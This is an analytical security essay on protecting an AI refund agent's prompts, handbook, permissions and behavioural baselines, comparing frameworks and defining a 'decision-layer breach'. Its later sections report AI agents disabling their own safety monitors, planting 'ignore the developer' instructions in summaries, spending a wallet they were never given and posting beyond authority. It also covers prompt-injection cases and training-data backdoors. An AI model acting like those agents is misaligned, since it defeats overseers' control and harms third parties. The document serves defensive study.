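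After an authorised change, the old baseline produces false alarms and the shop has to record a new one. This is a good moment for an attacker, because everyone expects the results to change. Before recording, the shop should use the version history to check the running prompt and handbook against the approved copies, and write down which canary answers should change. If staff extend the deadline from 30 to 45 days, the answer for day 31 should change but the answer for day 60 should not.

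The shop can usually take its time replacing a baseline. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's output more random, the detector's accuracy score fell only from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old baseline, and recording a new one brought it back to 0.814. A new model or a rewritten handbook would probably make the old baseline less useful than it was in that test, but the shop can run the old and new baselines side by side for a few weeks and have someone explain each difference between them.

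## Comparison with established security disciplines

Hardly any of the controls that protect the refund agent are specific to AI. Banks compared payments with a customer's usual behaviour long before language models existed, and software companies have reviewed and signed code for decades. A shop with security and finance staff therefore needs to know which parts of the decision layer those staff don't already cover.

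### What six disciplines already protect

Application security protects programs against people who use them in ways the developers didn't intend. Its specialists test whether a visitor can open another customer's order, or whether typed text can reach the database as a command. The discipline covers the routes by which an outsider could reach a stored prompt or handbook, as well as the model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack called Terminal DiLLMa, in which planted text led a model to produce control codes that the user's terminal window executed. Websites have long had a similar problem with text that a browser runs as a program, and the remedy is to remove the control codes before displaying the text.

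Input checks work less well against ordinary sentences. A delivery note asking for a refund is valid text of a permitted length, so a check on its form lets it through. Application security also tends to grade flaws one component at a time, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that CVSS suits ordinary flaws in an AI system but can't capture harm that develops across several components. A lookup tool that passes on delivery notes unfiltered might get a low score, even though the agent that reads them can pay refunds. An organisation can adjust a CVSS score for its own circumstances, but someone first has to notice that the tool feeds an agent with that permission.

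Tool permissions belong to identity and access management, which covers who is making a request and what they may use. It does not prevent an agent from taking a permitted action for a bad reason, as a confused deputy does. Managers who periodically review access rights would see that the refund agent may issue refunds and would rightly leave that permission in place. An agent's task can also change several times in an hour, much faster than access roles change. The coding agent Devin had a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet. Instructions planted on a website led Devin to use the tool to publish its entire file system and then send the attacker the address. An access specialist could have found that the tool's permission was too broad, but the right limit might still have depended on what each user asked Devin to do.

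Data security protects stored information with access rights, encryption and backups, and uses filters to detect confidential material leaving the company. It already covers the secrecy of the retrieval corpus and the agent's memory. The filters are easier to evade when a model can rewrite the data first. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a malicious message led the assistant to find private information, encode it and hide it in a harmless-looking link. A filter that searched for names or card numbers would probably have missed the encoded information.

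Databases can also protect integrity by rejecting impossible values, such as a refund deadline of more than 60 days. But they can't apply this check to a sentence in the handbook. If the shop moved the deadline from the handbook into a numeric field, the rule would stop an intruder from changing 30 to 300, but not from changing it to 59.

Software supply-chain security deals with components that come from outside. Specialists check signatures, pin the versions in use and keep a list of every component, called a software bill of materials. These methods work for a downloaded tool or an instruction file that arrives in a package. They work less well for a remote tool server, which can change a tool's description without releasing a new version. A bill of materials would probably list the shop's email library but leave out the tool descriptions and the handbook.

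The boundary between decision-layer security and supply-chain security is already blurring. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the GitHub MCP attack as a supply-chain failure. But GitHub's server was genuine, and the attacker's text came from a public bug report, so checking the server's signature would not have helped.

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on models themselves, including false training data, theft of a model and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Its classic problem is a small change to an image that makes a model give the wrong answer:

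f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x is the image and δ is the change. The limit ε keeps the change so small that a person would still give the same answer. This discipline has contributed the practice of testing defences against attackers who adapt, and it covers much of the research on prompt injection. It covers the altered handbook less well, because even a perfectly robust model would apply the false deadline.

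Companies also have internal controls against fraud, which protect money and accounts from staff as well as outsiders. These include the 200-euro approval limit and an auditor's comparison of this month's refunds with last month's, so they cover parts of the agent policy and the behavioural baseline. But they partly depend on employees' fear of dismissal or prosecution, which has no equivalent for a model. They are also designed for the pace of human work. A dishonest clerk might approve a few false claims a day, while a misled agent could approve hundreds before the monthly comparison.

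### Clark and Wilson's rules for trustworthy records

The closest older account of secure decisions comes from accounting. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial security. Military rules mainly kept secrets from unauthorized readers, while companies needed to prevent fraud and error in their records. Their paper led to a workshop that October. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the workshop laid a foundation for defining a model of information integrity.

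Clark and Wilson's model has four main elements:

- Constrained data items are the records whose integrity matters, such as the shop's payment ledger.
- Unconstrained data items are everything else, including whatever a customer types.
- Transformation procedures are the only programs that may change constrained items.
- Integrity verification procedures check that the records are in a valid state, for example by comparing the ledger with the bank statement.

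Someone must certify each transformation procedure before anyone uses it. In symbols, certification means that

if D is valid, then f(D, u) is valid for every input u

where D is the constrained data, f is the procedure and u is unconstrained input. The procedure has to turn u into a valid record or reject it, whatever u contains. The system also keeps a list of permitted combinations of person, procedure and data. A clerk might be allowed to run the refund procedure on the ledger but not on the payroll. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, and every procedure must add enough detail to a log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

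The shop could certify that its refund service never lets total refunds exceed an order's price, because a programmer can examine the code and account for every possible input. Nobody can do this for the model, because its possible inputs include every text a customer might write. The model's proposals therefore have to count as unconstrained data, like the customer's email. This leads to the same design as a reference monitor outside the model. The prompt and the handbook would be constrained items, which staff could change only through a procedure that requires a second person's approval.

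The Clark-Wilson model is more practical for the refund agent than Biba's strict rule, which would prevent strangers' messages from affecting payments at all. Clark-Wilson allows a certified procedure to turn untrusted input into a trusted record, much as endorsement does in systems that use labels.

A ledger can be valid even when the claims behind it are false. If a customer lies about a cracked kettle, the shop can record the refund perfectly and still lose 80 euros. Clark and Wilson addressed this with separation of duties, which splits a transaction among several people. One employee orders goods, another confirms their arrival and a third pays the supplier, so getting a false invoice paid takes at least two dishonest people. The shop could similarly require the warehouse to confirm that the kettle came back broken before finance pays. An agent that assesses the claim, issues the refund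 and writes to the customer combines duties that a careful company would separate.

Dividing the work among several agents helps only if they fail independently. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). But the same text may cause two copies of the same model to make the same error, in which case the combined rate could stay close to 5%. If a customer returns a kettle, a warehouse employee who opens the parcel adds more protection than a second copy of the model, because the employee can check the kettle itself instead of relying on the customer's description.

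When Clark and Wilson published their integrity model in 1987, the rule for a decision was usually written in program code or a clerk's instructions, and certifying the code largely certified the decision. With an agent, an organisation can approve every word of the prompt and handbook and still not know how the model will apply them to the next claim. Clark and Wilson's rules can therefore protect the records an agent works with, but they can't certify its judgement.

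### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares older security principles with eleven attacks on real products. A table in the paper records which principles each attack violated:

- Secure information flow failed in all eleven.
- Least privilege failed in six.
- Complete mediation, which requires a check on every request, failed in three.
- Tamper resistance, which protects the trusted components from alteration, failed in two.
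- Allowance for human error failed in two.

In one of the tampering cases, the coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file. Planted text got it to add commands to the list it could run automatically, or to add a server the attacker controlled. A traditional security team would know to store the settings where the agent can't change them.

The exact counts aren't very reliable, because the paper's descriptions of three attacks don't match its table. Counting from the descriptions gives seven failures of least privilege, four of complete mediation, three of tamper resistance and one of allowance for human error. The order stays the same, with information flow first and least privilege second.

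Human error probably played a larger part than either count suggests. The paper's definition includes administrators who make a policy too permissive and developers who make mistakes in a check. By that standard, Claude Code's developers made an error when they allowed the ping command without approval, but the table doesn't count it. Nor does the table count the attack on the code editor Cursor, which also looks like human error because it worked only if a developer had switched off approvals.

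The perfect score for information flow has two other likely explanations. First, ten of the eleven cases come from one blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation, and many of the blog's demonstrations involve getting data out of a product. Second, the paper interprets the principle broadly. It defines secure information flow mainly as protection against leaks, but in Devin's case it counts accepting instructions from an unknown source as a violation. On that reading, every successful prompt injection violates the principle. The result still helps defenders by identifying a control that most companies lack, but it doesn't show that leaks are the most common kind of attack.

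### Where the older principles fit badly

The paper identifies three ways in which agents don't fit the usual security architecture. First, an agent's policy has to change with its task, unlike a phone app's permissions. Web pages are a closer comparison because they can load new code while someone is using them, much as an agent can find new instructions in a manual. Browsers let a website's owner specify in advance which addresses may supply code, and they can confine embedded content to a restricted frame. But an agent often can't tell where an instruction came from, and its user may not know at the start which sources the task will require.

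The second problem is that when a language model writes or enforces the policy, its decisions are probabilistic and nobody can calculate how often they will be wrong. Cryptography also accepts a tiny chance that an attacker will guess a key, but mathematicians can calculate that chance under stated assumptions. A single random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸.

Third, people state rules at a higher level than software can enforce. A manager may say "don't give customer data to strangers", but the operating system deals with files and network connections. Conventional systems divide this work between layers. An operating system can restrict which folders a browser may write to, and the browser decides which website receives which cookie. Agents turn a broad request directly into tool calls, with no intermediate layer where someone could attach the rule. The practical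 result appeared in guardscope's replay of fixed actions, where each control missed actions that another covered.

### Is this a new discipline?

The break-in at McKinsey's Lilli platform started a dispute about whether prompts need a new kind of security. CodeWall called prompts "the new Crown Jewel assets", using security teams' term for the assets whose loss would harm a company most. It argued that companies have spent decades protecting code and servers, but rarely give prompts access controls, version histories or checks for tampering. CodeWall sells security testing, so it benefits if customers believe this.

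D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which also sells tools for testing AI applications, takes the opposite view in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. He sees a familiar series of software flaws that happened to reach an AI system. He says AI increased the possible damage but had nothing to do with how the intruder got in. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, agrees that the failure was conventional, but would still treat prompts and configurations as among the most valuable assets to protect.

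A competent traditional team should have found most of the flaws. Such teams routinely test for pages that need no login and check whether one user can read another's search history. The database flaw was harder to find. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it. Kiledjian explains that most tests examine the values a user submits, whereas this flaw was in the field names. But D'Angelo points out that OWASP's published advice on SQL injection already warns that parameterised queries don't protect table and column names. A careful code reviewer could have applied that advice.

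Read-only access to the prompts would have limited the damage even if the team had missed the flaw. This is an application of least privilege, a principle established since the 1970s. To apply it, the team would have needed to know that this table controlled the answers a whole firm received, but ordinary software has tables like that too, such as one that holds payment limits. The Lilli case therefore supports D'Angelo's position better than CodeWall's.

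The Stack also quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, who considers the flaws classic but says traditional frameworks have no category for writable prompts. That may be true of older frameworks, but ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, included a technique for modifying an agent's configuration by October 2025, several months before the break-in.

The case for new skills is stronger for attacks that involve no conventional flaw. When a customer plants an instruction in a delivery note, the customer is logged in, the field accepts text and every program works as its developers intended. A vulnerability scanner would report nothing. It would also miss a prompt edit that passes review but affects the model in a way the reviewer didn't expect. A programmer can usually trace what a changed line of code will do, but the effect of a changed sentence in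 a prompt has to be measured over many runs. Traditional teams rarely have experience with such measurements, or with attackers who search automatically for persuasive wording.

An attacker gains more power by editing a prompt than by copying it, so "crown jewels", which suggests theft, is also a misleading comparison. The prompt needs the same kind of protection as a company's payment limits, which many employees may know but only a few may change.

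On this evidence, the decision layer needs a specialism within existing security work more than a separate discipline. The shop's application team can secure access to the prompt, and finance can be responsible for the refund rules. Someone else has to test how the model behaves when a customer tries to mislead it, and needs enough authority to delay a release.

### What official and industry frameworks cover

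OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks relevant to the decision layer. It released a new edition of the list for language-model applications in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the top three risks are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs.

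For this edition, OWASP compared experts' rankings with thousands of recorded incidents. The two differ sharply on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by the number of incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop such attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any rare event. Public records may also be more likely to include failures that anyone can notice, such as a chatbot's false statements, than attacks that result in a normal-looking refund. The ranking of excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has firmer support. In an OWASP announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says it is the risk on which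 experts and the incident record agree most clearly.

OWASP's separate list for agents, from December 2025, includes misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and poisoning of memory and context. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* says the poisoning category covers retrieval stores as well as memory. Compromised prompts and tools from suppliers have their own category, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

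MITRE ATLAS describes attackers' techniques instead of ranking risks. Version 5.0.0 of its data contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and introduced three levels of evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines an attack as "feasible" if it has been shown in research, "demonstrated" if it has been shown on a realistic system and "realized" if it has been used in a real incident. The technique of modifying an agent's configuration covers system prompts, knowledge sources and the settings of connected tools. PromptRiskDB's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a third-party copy of the entry, lists it as demonstrated. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) included this technique among the common ones in its investigations of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

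NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning defines types of attack, including indirect prompt injection. NIST's control overlays are meant to tell organisations what to do, by adapting its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular situations. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. SP 800-53 already contains controls for approving configuration changes, limiting privileges, enforcing access rules and protecting audit records.

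Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the six that creates a legal duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

In the table, "named" means the framework has a specific entry for attacks on the asset or for protecting it. "Partly" means the framework covers one aspect or applies only through a general rule.

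| Framework | System prompt | Retrieval corpus | Tool permissions | Agent policy | Behavioural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for language-model applications, 2026 | Partly: exposure of hidden context | Named: vector and embedding weaknesses | Named: excessive agency | Gap | Gap |
| OWASP list for agents, 2025 | Partly: compromised prompts from suppliers | Named: memory and context poisoning | Named: tool misuse and privilege abuse | Gap | Gap |
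| MITRE ATLAS | Named: modified configuration | Named: modified configuration | Partly: tool settings | Partly: other settings | Gap |
| NIST taxonomy | Partly: extraction | Named: indirect prompt injection | Partly: misuse of agents | Gap | Gap |
| NIST overlays, as proposed in 2025 | Partly: change control | Partly: integrity checks | Named: least privilege | Partly: access enforcement | Partly: protection of audit records |
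| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Partly: general duty | Partly: general duty | Partly: general duty | Partly: general duty | Gap |

Behavioural baselines have the weakest coverage. Several frameworks recommend monitoring, but none has a separate category for attackers who slowly shift the record of normal behaviour. Agent policies have the next weakest coverage. OWASP has begun to address them outside its two lists, with an Agent Control Standard for enforcing rules while an agent runs. A risk's absence from a list of ten doesn't prove that the editors overlooked it, since they may have ranked it lower.

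An entry may also lack a remedy. PromptRiskDB shows no mitigations for modified configurations, though it is a third-party copy and may be out of date. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a page in its catalogue of defences, defines the attack but doesn't link it to any components that a defender would need to protect. The shop could use ATLAS to identify a threat to its prompt, then use NIST's older catalogue to find the control that requires approval of changes.

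Comparisons by companies that sell their own framework need particular caution. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) rated several frameworks on seven aspects and gave only Cisco's full marks on all of them. In December 2025, it gave ATLAS a "No" for attacks involving tools and multiple agents. But Zenity, which worked with MITRE on an update to ATLAS, reports that ATLAS had gained 14 techniques and subtechniques for agents, and several of these were already in version 5.0.0 that October.

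General security frameworks are also starting to cover attacks that involve AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October 2026 version of ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, added techniques that target or use AI. A company that already checks its defences against ATT&CK can therefore include some of these attacks in its usual checks.

The legal duty in Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as a model that scores job applicants, and would not normally cover an agent that handles a shop's refunds. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027. The article mentions manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause errors, but not system prompts or retrieval corpora.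 Its general wording would still cover an outsider who exploited a flaw to change them.

The duty in Article 15 also falls mainly on the provider that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An employer that uses a recruitment system, for example, may write the prompt and maintain the documents the system retrieves, so the company with the legal duty may not control the text that most needs protection. Article 15 refers to unauthorised third parties, so it is doubtful whether it covers an employee who bypasses a review, as somebody at xAI did when changing Grok's prompt.

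## Where the decision layer ends

Incident procedures and contracts, like laws, need a line between what counts as a breach and what doesn't. One candidate depends on rights instead of on who is inside or outside the company:

A decision-layer breach is a change to, or use of, a part of the decision layer by someone without the right to make it.

In symbols, let R be the set of permitted combinations of party, operation and part. An event is a breach if

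(p, o, a) ∉ R

where party p performs operation o (a change or a use) on part a. For the refund agent, R contains (handbook editor, change, handbook) but not (customer, change, handbook). The intruder who extended the returns deadline to 300 days committed a breach, and so did whoever changed Grok's prompt at xAI without a review. An editor's typing error is not a breach. Five harder cases show where the definition needs revision.

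### A backdoor in the weights

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A backdoor is a kind of subversion. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A refund agent with a backdoor might approve any claim that mentions a certain brand of tea, even though its prompt, handbook and permissions match the approved copies.

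Such an attack may need very few documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a training set of 250 million documents, that would be one in a million. Today's leading models are probably much larger than the ones tested, so the number needed to plant a backdoor in them is less certain.

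The shop's checks would probably miss the backdoor. Canary claims reveal it only if they contain the trigger, and an attacker can require two triggers at once so that the developer's tests don't set it off. A statistical comparison with a trusted copy of the model also fails if that copy has the same backdoor.

Under the candidate definition, a backdoored model is not a breach of the decision layer, because the layer doesn't include the model's weights. The definition could be extended to cover them, but the shop can't inspect or repair the weights of a model it rents. The developer is responsible for the main remedies, such as auditing the training data and controlling access to the training systems. Leaving the weights out is therefore more useful, though it means accepting that a decision can be insecure without a breach of the decision layer. The refund service will still reject an unapproved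 2,000-euro refund requested by a backdoored model.

The boundary is less clear if the shop trains a model on its own past claims. An intruder who edits the claims log before training has changed part of the decision layer, even though the harm comes through the weights. This is a breach because the definition depends on which part the intruder changed, not on where the damage appears.

### An agent that oversteps without an attacker

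The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. OpenAI didn't know whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

If "someone" in the candidate definition means a person, no breach occurred, even though a safeguard changed without its owner's permission. The definition should therefore cover any person or program. This doesn't imply that agents have intentions, since operating systems have long restricted what programs may change without assuming that programs have intentions.

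A harder problem is that an agent often has permission to change the part in question. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that put instructions into its summaries of its own context, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The model was presumably supposed to write summaries, as the refund agent is supposed to write notes about customers, but it had no authority to overrule the developer. R therefore has to specify what each party may use its access for, as well as who may edit what.

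The ability to act doesn't imply the right to act. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and used the funds to complete its task. In its recorded reasoning, the model described the money as "effectively abandoned", but the wallet's owner had not authorised the model to use it.

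A wrong action is a breach only if nobody delegated the decision to the agent. If the refund agent refunds the wrong one of a customer's two lamps, it makes a mistake in a decision that the shop delegated to it. If it signs a new contract with the courier, it commits a breach, because nobody delegated that decision. The agent that tried to delete a job with a similar name on a shared computer cluster shows that the same misunderstanding can cause either a mistake or a breach. Deleting the wrong one of the user's own jobs would have been a mistake, but deleting a colleague's would have been a breach.

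### A prompt that works against users

Suppose the shop's manager adds a line to the system prompt: "Tell customers that the deadline has passed unless they complain twice." Honest customers lose money, but there is no breach, because the manager owns the prompt, a colleague approves the change and the version history records it.

Calling this a breach would be unhelpful, because the shop's security controls would protect the manager's instructions. A digital signature on the prompt would even stop a well-meaning employee from removing the line. Customers need protection from outside the shop, such as consumer law, a regulator with access to the prompt, or a journalist who tests the agent.

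The answer changes if the agent acts with the user's authority. Suppose a customer gives a shopping assistant a bank card to buy the best kettle under 80 euros, but the operator has told the assistant to choose the kettle that earns the operator the highest commission. The operator is entitled to edit its own prompt, but it commits a breach here by using the customer's spending authority for a purpose the customer did not agree to.

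The definition therefore has to specify whose permission counts. For the handbook it is the shop's, and for the card it is the customer's. An operator can't avoid the problem by writing itself into R, but it can ask for consent. If the customer accepted a long contract that mentions "sponsored recommendations" near the end, a court may have to decide whether the customer consented.

### Pages written for AI readers

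Companies have long adapted their web pages to search engines, and they can do the same for AI systems. A kettle maker might put the capacity and boiling time in a plain table so that a shopping assistant can find them. It might also add text that human visitors can't see, telling assistants to recommend only this kettle. The maker has the right to edit its own website, so the candidate definition treats both changes as harmless.

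It is too lenient because it covers the maker's right to change the page but not the limits on what the page may control. A product page may supply facts about a kettle but may not determine what the assistant recommends, which makes the hidden instruction, but not the table, a breach.

A false statement is harder to classify. If the page claims that the kettle boils in 30 seconds and it takes three minutes, the maker has lied, but a product page is a normal source for boiling times. Aydin goes further than the revised definition and treats legitimate inputs that corrupt a system's reasoning, including emotional framing, as a security problem of their own. This view has the advantage of covering attacks that access controls and encryption can't stop. But ordinary advertising also uses emotional framing, and if every misleading page counted as poisoning, security teams would have to police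 advertising.

Deception about the source is a better place to draw the line. Suppose the maker runs ten review sites that appear independent, or shows AI systems a different page from the one people see. An assistant that weighs several sources would count the maker's opinion ten times, or quote a page its user can't check. A practical test is whether the text would still persuade users who could see it and its author's name. The table passes this test, while the hidden instruction and the disguised review sites would probably fail.

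The test doesn't settle every case. A company could use an automated search to find wording that retrieval systems rank highly, and the result might look like normal prose with an honest signature. This resembles ordinary search-engine optimisation, and whether it is acceptable may depend on the ranking service's rules.

Public text can also change a model permanently. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that became part of the training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then bypass the model's restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne count this as an attack, even though anyone may publish code and the developer chose what to collect. Their classification is reasonable because the text was meant to plant a hidden behaviour.

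### People who defer to AI advice

Cognitive security aims to protect human judgement from manipulation, and its supporters would include the judgement of the colleague who approves large refunds. In *CogSLLaM*, Mator, Johnson and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for language models because mistaken or misleading answers can shape what users understand and decide. They consider threats from an answer's information, meaning and style. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, Schneier (2026) recommends a scheme by K. Melton that describes the mind in computing terms, with five levels from the senses to culture.

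*Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, uses the term "decision integrity" for an institution's ability to keep a correct shared understanding when plausible falsehoods enter channels it trusts. In one of its examples, a fabricated summary misleads an official who never sees the original document, while the network stays up and the logs look normal.

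There is a good case for including people, because an approval rule is only as strong as the person who applies it. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. But judgement is unlike the other assets because nobody else has the right to decide its correct state. The shop can't restore a colleague's opinion to an approved version the way it can restore last week's handbook. A reader of Schneier's blog warned that testing and repairing people's cognitive weaknesses "risks crossing into manipulation itself". Another was wary of comparing brains to computers because such comparisons tend to confuse matters.

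It makes more sense to protect what the colleague's judgement depends on: the evidence on the approval screen, the record of where that evidence came from, and the colleague's time and freedom to refuse. An attacker who slants the agent's summary commits a breach by steering a decision without the authority to do so. If the colleague trusts a summary that is wrong but has not been tampered with, there is no breach, but the error shows that the shop's approval step is weak.

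After these cases, the definition reads:

A decision-layer breach occurs when a person or program changes a part of the decision layer, uses that part, or steers a decision through it, beyond what the holder of the relevant right has authorised.

### Security, safety or both

Under the revised definition, weakening a monitor is a breach. People also call this a safety failure, but whether it is one depends on how they distinguish safety failures from breaches.

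Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. Safety means avoiding unintended harm, and security means withstanding deliberate attacks. The distinction is useful because a defence against accidents may be worthless against an attacker. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message m. To detect random noise on the line, she adds a checksum, CRC(m), which Bob recalculates. This doesn't help against a person who alters the message, because that person can calculate a new checksum. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs an authentication code, MAC(m, k), which nobody can produce without the secret key k.

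But defenders often have to act before they know someone's intent. A customer who enters a neighbour's order number may have mistyped or may be snooping, and the shop should withhold the record either way. With agents, it isn't clear who counts as an adversary. Lin and colleagues treat misaligned objectives as a safety problem, while Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents among the attackers, alongside hostile states and terrorists.

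Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They use this distinction to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Critics argue that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is too poor to be dangerous. Even if the critics are right about safety, the jailbreak is a security failure because it bypassed a restriction that was supposed to hold, and that failure will matter more as models improve.

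The distinction between safety and security becomes hard to apply when one organisation's system is part of another's environment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system was harming others, and a security failure for Hugging Face, which had an intruder.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, a paper from November, uses policy enforcement as the criterion. In computing, a security policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. If A is the set of authorised states and sₜ is the state at time t, a breach occurs when

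sₜ ∉ A

The international standard that Singhal cites defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Safety therefore concerns the whole system, including its users. A security policy, by contrast, can cover a single component, and its owner decides when it is good enough.

Singhal applies this to the safety frameworks of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which define capability thresholds for models and the safeguards required above them. Each company writes its own thresholds and checks whether its models stay within its limits. Singhal concludes that much of what these companies call safety is actually security. These checks can show that a model obeys its developer's rules, but not that the risk from its use is acceptable to society. The deceptive refund prompt is an example of this gap,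 because customers lose money even though the shop never enters an unauthorised state.

Singhal thinks the strongest objection is that the frameworks already assess deployment risks and remaining harm and assign responsibility for them. Singhal replies that the developer still chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. This is a fair criticism of the developer's independence, but it doesn't quite establish a difference in kind. An aircraft maker that graded its own crash tests would have a conflict of interest but would still be testing safety. Policy enforcement is also a weak criterion because it can't identify a bad policy or a harm that no rule mentions.

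| Case | By intent | By what is protected | By policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants a backdoor | Security | Security, and safety once it harms people | Security |
| An agent weakens its monitoring | Safety, unless the agent counts as an adversary | Neither fits well without an outside attacker or harm to others | Security |
| The shop's prompt deceives customers | Neither fits well: the harm is deliberate, but nobody attacks the system | Safety | No breach |
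| A product page hides an instruction | Security | Security, and safety if the buyer loses money | Security, if the policy limits what pages may decide |
| A colleague trusts an honest but wrong summary | Safety | Safety | No breach |

When an agent weakens its own monitoring, it is most useful to treat the incident as both a security failure and a safety failure. It is a security failure because a program changed a safeguard without authority, and better access controls on the monitor's settings could have prevented the change. It is also a safety failure because the model's behaviour caused it, and that behaviour may appear elsewhere in a form that no access control covers.

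### What the boundary changes in practice

The choice of term affects who has to answer for an incident. If a company calls an event misalignment, attention goes to the model and the researchers who train it, rather than to the team that left access open, as it would if the company called the event a missing access control. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both insufficient controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. Singhal wants incident reports to state who decided, as well as what the model did. For a wrongful refund, such a report would name the people who chose the model, approved the prompt and granted the payment permission.

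Definitions also determine what a company must report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. The wiki posts did not clearly fit either category, and OpenAI treated them as misalignment. Under the revised definition, they would count as a breach if nobody had authorised the agents to post there, which seems likely.

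On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing cases of misalignment, which any employee can flag. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones take longer. These deadlines help only once someone has noticed the incident. Forlini counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October, most of which happened in May or June but were discovered or disclosed months later.

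The Australian Institute of International Affairs article proposes widening reporting to include "semantic failures", in which every program keeps running but an organisation acts on a false premise. This definition would cover the altered handbook, but also many ordinary misunderstandings, so it needs a severity threshold. The revised boundary needs one too, because it counts even a single unauthorised note in an agent's memory as a breach.

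Testing changes too, because accidents and attacks have different probabilities. Qi and colleagues note that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions. A shop with 1,000 claims a month would wait 83 years on average for such an accident, but an attacker who knew the right wording could cause it with the first claim. Safety testers can therefore estimate how often failures occur in normal use, while security testers have to look for the worst case. A narrow definition can leave out one kind of work. Qi and colleagues report that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries.

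Testing only for attackers misses failures that occur without one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

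If the boundary includes what people see when they approve an action, the tests have to include people. The Australian article proposes exercises before deployment that check whether, under attack, staff and AI tools still agree on what is happening, who has authority and which action is authorised. The shop could send its refund team a forged message from the finance manager that raises the approval limit to 500 euros for the day, and have the agent's summary repeat the new figure. The team passes if somebody phones the manager before the first payment goes out.
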